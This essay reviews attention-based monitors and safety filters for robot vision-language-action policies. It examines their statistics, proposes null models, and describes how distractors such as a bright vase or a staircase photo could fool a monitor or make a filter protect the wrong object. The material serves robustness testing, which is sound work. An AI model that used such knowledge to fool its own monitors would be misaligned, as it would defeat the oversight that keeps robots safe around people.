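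They compared maps from different stages of the same route using cosine similarity, which is 100% when two maps have the same pattern. The average similarity was 96.8% for TAM, an existing method, and 57.4% for their own. They treat the lower figure as an improvement, but the robot's view also changes between stages, and a map of pure visual salience would change with it. If the stage had little influence on a policy, a map that hardly changed might be more accurate. Replaying the same images with a different instruction would isolate the effect of the instruction.

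Their masking test is more informative. They hid the regions that a map highlighted, measured how much less probable the policy's chosen action became, and subtracted the average effect of hiding random regions:

effect = log(p / p_highlighted) − average of log(p / p_random)

where p is the probability of the action with nothing hidden, and the other two are its probabilities with the highlighted or random regions hidden. If hiding the highlighted regions lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5, and hiding random regions always lowers it to 0.7, the effect is 0.47 − 0.13 = 0.34. They also measured how much of the highlighted area lay on kinds of object related to the instruction. The table gives both results for one policy, NaVILA, on two sets of instructions called R2R and RxR.

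| Method | Masking effect, R2R | Area related to instruction, R2R | Masking effect, RxR | Area related to instruction, RxR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-aware method | 0.32 | 43.7% | 0.28 | 42.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 35.9% | 0.28 | 28.6% |
| TAM | 0.15 | 7.1% | 0.23 | 6.2% |
| DEX-AR | 0.15 | 9.1% | 0.21 | 7.0% |

The random masks control for the disturbance that any mask causes, but not for salience, because a random mask will often cover plain wall or floor. Masks placed by a salience model would be a tougher comparison. In the RxR results, the new method's maps agreed with the instruction much better than Grad-CAM's did, but the regions highlighted by the two methods had about the same influence on the action, so closer agreement with the instruction does not imply more influence.

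Yao and colleagues then used their maps to explain three failures. In one, the instruction was to pass a stove while entering a dining room, but the robot turned towards the stove. The map highlighted the stove, and the word "stove" received more weight than "passing by". They conclude that the policy found the landmark but neglected the action. This is plausible, but the same pattern may also be common in successful episodes. Testing whether it is a sign of failure would require counting how often it occurs in both.

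### Heads that detect a lost robot

A monitor, which raises an alarm when some signal suggests that the robot is failing, depends on this kind of count. It can be useful even if nobody knows what causes the signal, as long as the signal predicts failure in episodes that were not used to design the monitor.

Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, built a monitor for path deviation in NaVILA, which has 1,024 attention heads. They looked for heads that link the oldest camera images to the start of the instruction and the newest images to its end. From these they chose the three whose focus differed most between robots on the route and robots moving away from it.

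The monitor measures how widely the three heads spread their attention over the instruction and divides this by its average over the previous ten steps. It raises an alarm if the ratio stays above 0.95 for nine steps in a row. Jeong and colleagues chose the heads and settings on training episodes and kept them fixed for the test. The results are for R2R instructions in unfamiliar buildings.

| Signal | Lost robots detected | False alarms |
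|---|---|---|
| Attention of three heads | 41.9% | 9.6% |
| Robot has barely moved | 29.6% | 5.9% |
| Robot has not moved after a forward command | 1.5% | 6.3% |

The robot left its route in 810 of the 1,839 episodes, so at these rates the attention monitor would have raised about 340 correct alarms and 100 false ones. It missed more than half of the lost robots but detected many more than either simple rule. Some of its advantage over the first rule comes from its higher false alarm rate. On the RxR instructions, with heads and settings chosen using RxR's training episodes, it detected 32.7% of lost robots in unfamiliar buildings, with 9.7% false alarms.

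Jeong and colleagues explain the signal as a breakdown in the link between the instruction and what the robot sees, but the alarm rule allows other explanations. A ratio of 1 means the spread of attention equals its recent average, so attention that merely stays steady for nine steps sets off the alarm. The rule also can't fire in very short episodes. If lost robots tend to drive for longer, a plain step counter might detect some of them too, which would make it a useful null model. If the counter did fairly well, the monitor could still be worth using, but the case for a breakdown in the link would be weaker.

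### A safety filter that reads the target from attention

*Your Model Already Knows* uses attention to find the object that a robot arm is supposed to pick up, so that a filter can keep the gripper away from everything else. The filter adds up the attention each object receives from a single head over recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter exempts it. Otherwise it protects every object. It then changes the arm's commands as little as possible to avoid the protected objects.

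The researchers tested the filter in simulation on π0.5. They compared it with a fixed filter that received the obstacle's true position at the start of each episode and never updated it. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the arm completed its task without a collision, averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Obstacle | No filter | Fixed filter | Attention filter |
|---|---|---|---|
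| Stationary, near the target | 11.5% | 63.1% | 59.9% |
| Stationary, in the arm's way | 20.0% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| Moving | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

With stationary obstacles, the attention filter performed nearly as well as a fixed filter that was given the obstacle's location. It did much better than the fixed filter when obstacles moved, but it also tracked every object's movement, and tracking alone would probably have prevented many of the collisions. Giving the fixed filter the same tracker would show how much the attention contributes.

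If a conspicuous object near the target, such as a bright vase, drew the most attention, the filter would stop protecting the vase and start keeping the gripper away from the object it was meant to pick up. Requiring the top score to lead by a clear margin helps only when the scores are close. Dividing by area prevents large objects from scoring highest through size alone, but a small object in front of an attention sink could get a very high score.

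The head might also identify the right object while the arm goes somewhere else. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, π0.5 often attended to an object the experimenters had moved but reached for its old position. In that case the filter should still protect whatever is now there, so the task would fail but the arm might not hit anything.

### OGAM as a monitor

Darwish and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether attention explains a model's decisions, and instead test whether it predicts failure. Their monitor, OGAM, tracks the shares of attention that go to the objects named in the instruction, the other object with the most attention, all remaining objects, and the gripper while a robot arm works.

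OGAM compares how these shares change during a run with how they changed in one recorded successful run. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of either sequence so that a slow run can match a fast one. After the first two seconds, it stops the arm if the mismatch stays above a threshold for three seconds. Darwish and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, aiming for a false alarm in about 5% of them.

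OGAM was tested on four policies with reworded instructions for ten simulated tasks, and each episode was limited to 20 seconds. The comparison applied the same stopping rule to the arm's actions without using attention.

| Policy | Failures stopped by OGAM | Successes stopped by mistake | Median time of stop in failed runs | Failures stopped using actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s | 72% |
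| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s | 80% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s | 100% |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s | 100% |

Attention clearly predicted failure, but the arm's actions predicted it almost as well for three of the four policies. Most of OGAM's advantage comes from about ten extra failures detected with OpenVLA. Some samples are also small, and a result of 11 out of 11 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 72%.

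The attention share of the named objects by itself detected only 40% to 82% of failures under the same rule. Adding the other shares and the order of events improved detection considerably. In most of the failures that OGAM did not detect, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it.

A timer would be a hard null model for OGAM to beat. Failed episodes always run for the full 20 seconds, while successful ones end as soon as the arm completes its task. A timer set to the length of the slowest successful runs would stop nearly every failure and few successes, so to improve on it, OGAM has to stop failures sooner. Its median stop at 5 seconds with π0.5 is promising.

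Darwish and colleagues also report that OGAM rejected all 87 of the unfamiliar instructions they tried with OpenVLA. But OpenVLA didn't complete any of them, and a monitor that rejected every unfamiliar instruction would have got the same result.

### Testing monitors with distractors

A signal that predicts failure in one set of scenes may stop doing so when the scenes change. In the OGAM experiments, the objects were always in the same places, and the successful recordings came from those same scenes. If someone leaves a bright red mug on the table and the policy attends to it while still doing its task properly, OGAM may find a mismatch with the recording and stop the arm.

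To measure this risk, an experimenter can add the mug to episodes that the policy completes without it and count the extra false stops. Repeating the episodes with a dull mug of the same size in the same place would show whether the stops are caused by the mug's conspicuousness or by the presence of any extra object. The experimenter should also add both mugs to episodes that fail, because a distractor could mask a failure as well as produce what looks like one.

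Jeong and colleagues' monitor needs a different distractor because its signal depends on how attention spreads over the instruction's words. If the instruction mentions a staircase, a large photograph of a staircase on the wrong wall might hold the heads' attention on that word while the robot drives the wrong way. The experimenter could compare that photograph with an equally bright one of something the instruction doesn't mention.

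For the safety filter, the experimenter can place a conspicuous object beside the target and count how often the filter exempts that object from protection. This count matters more than the overall collision rate, because an arm may happen to miss an unprotected object.
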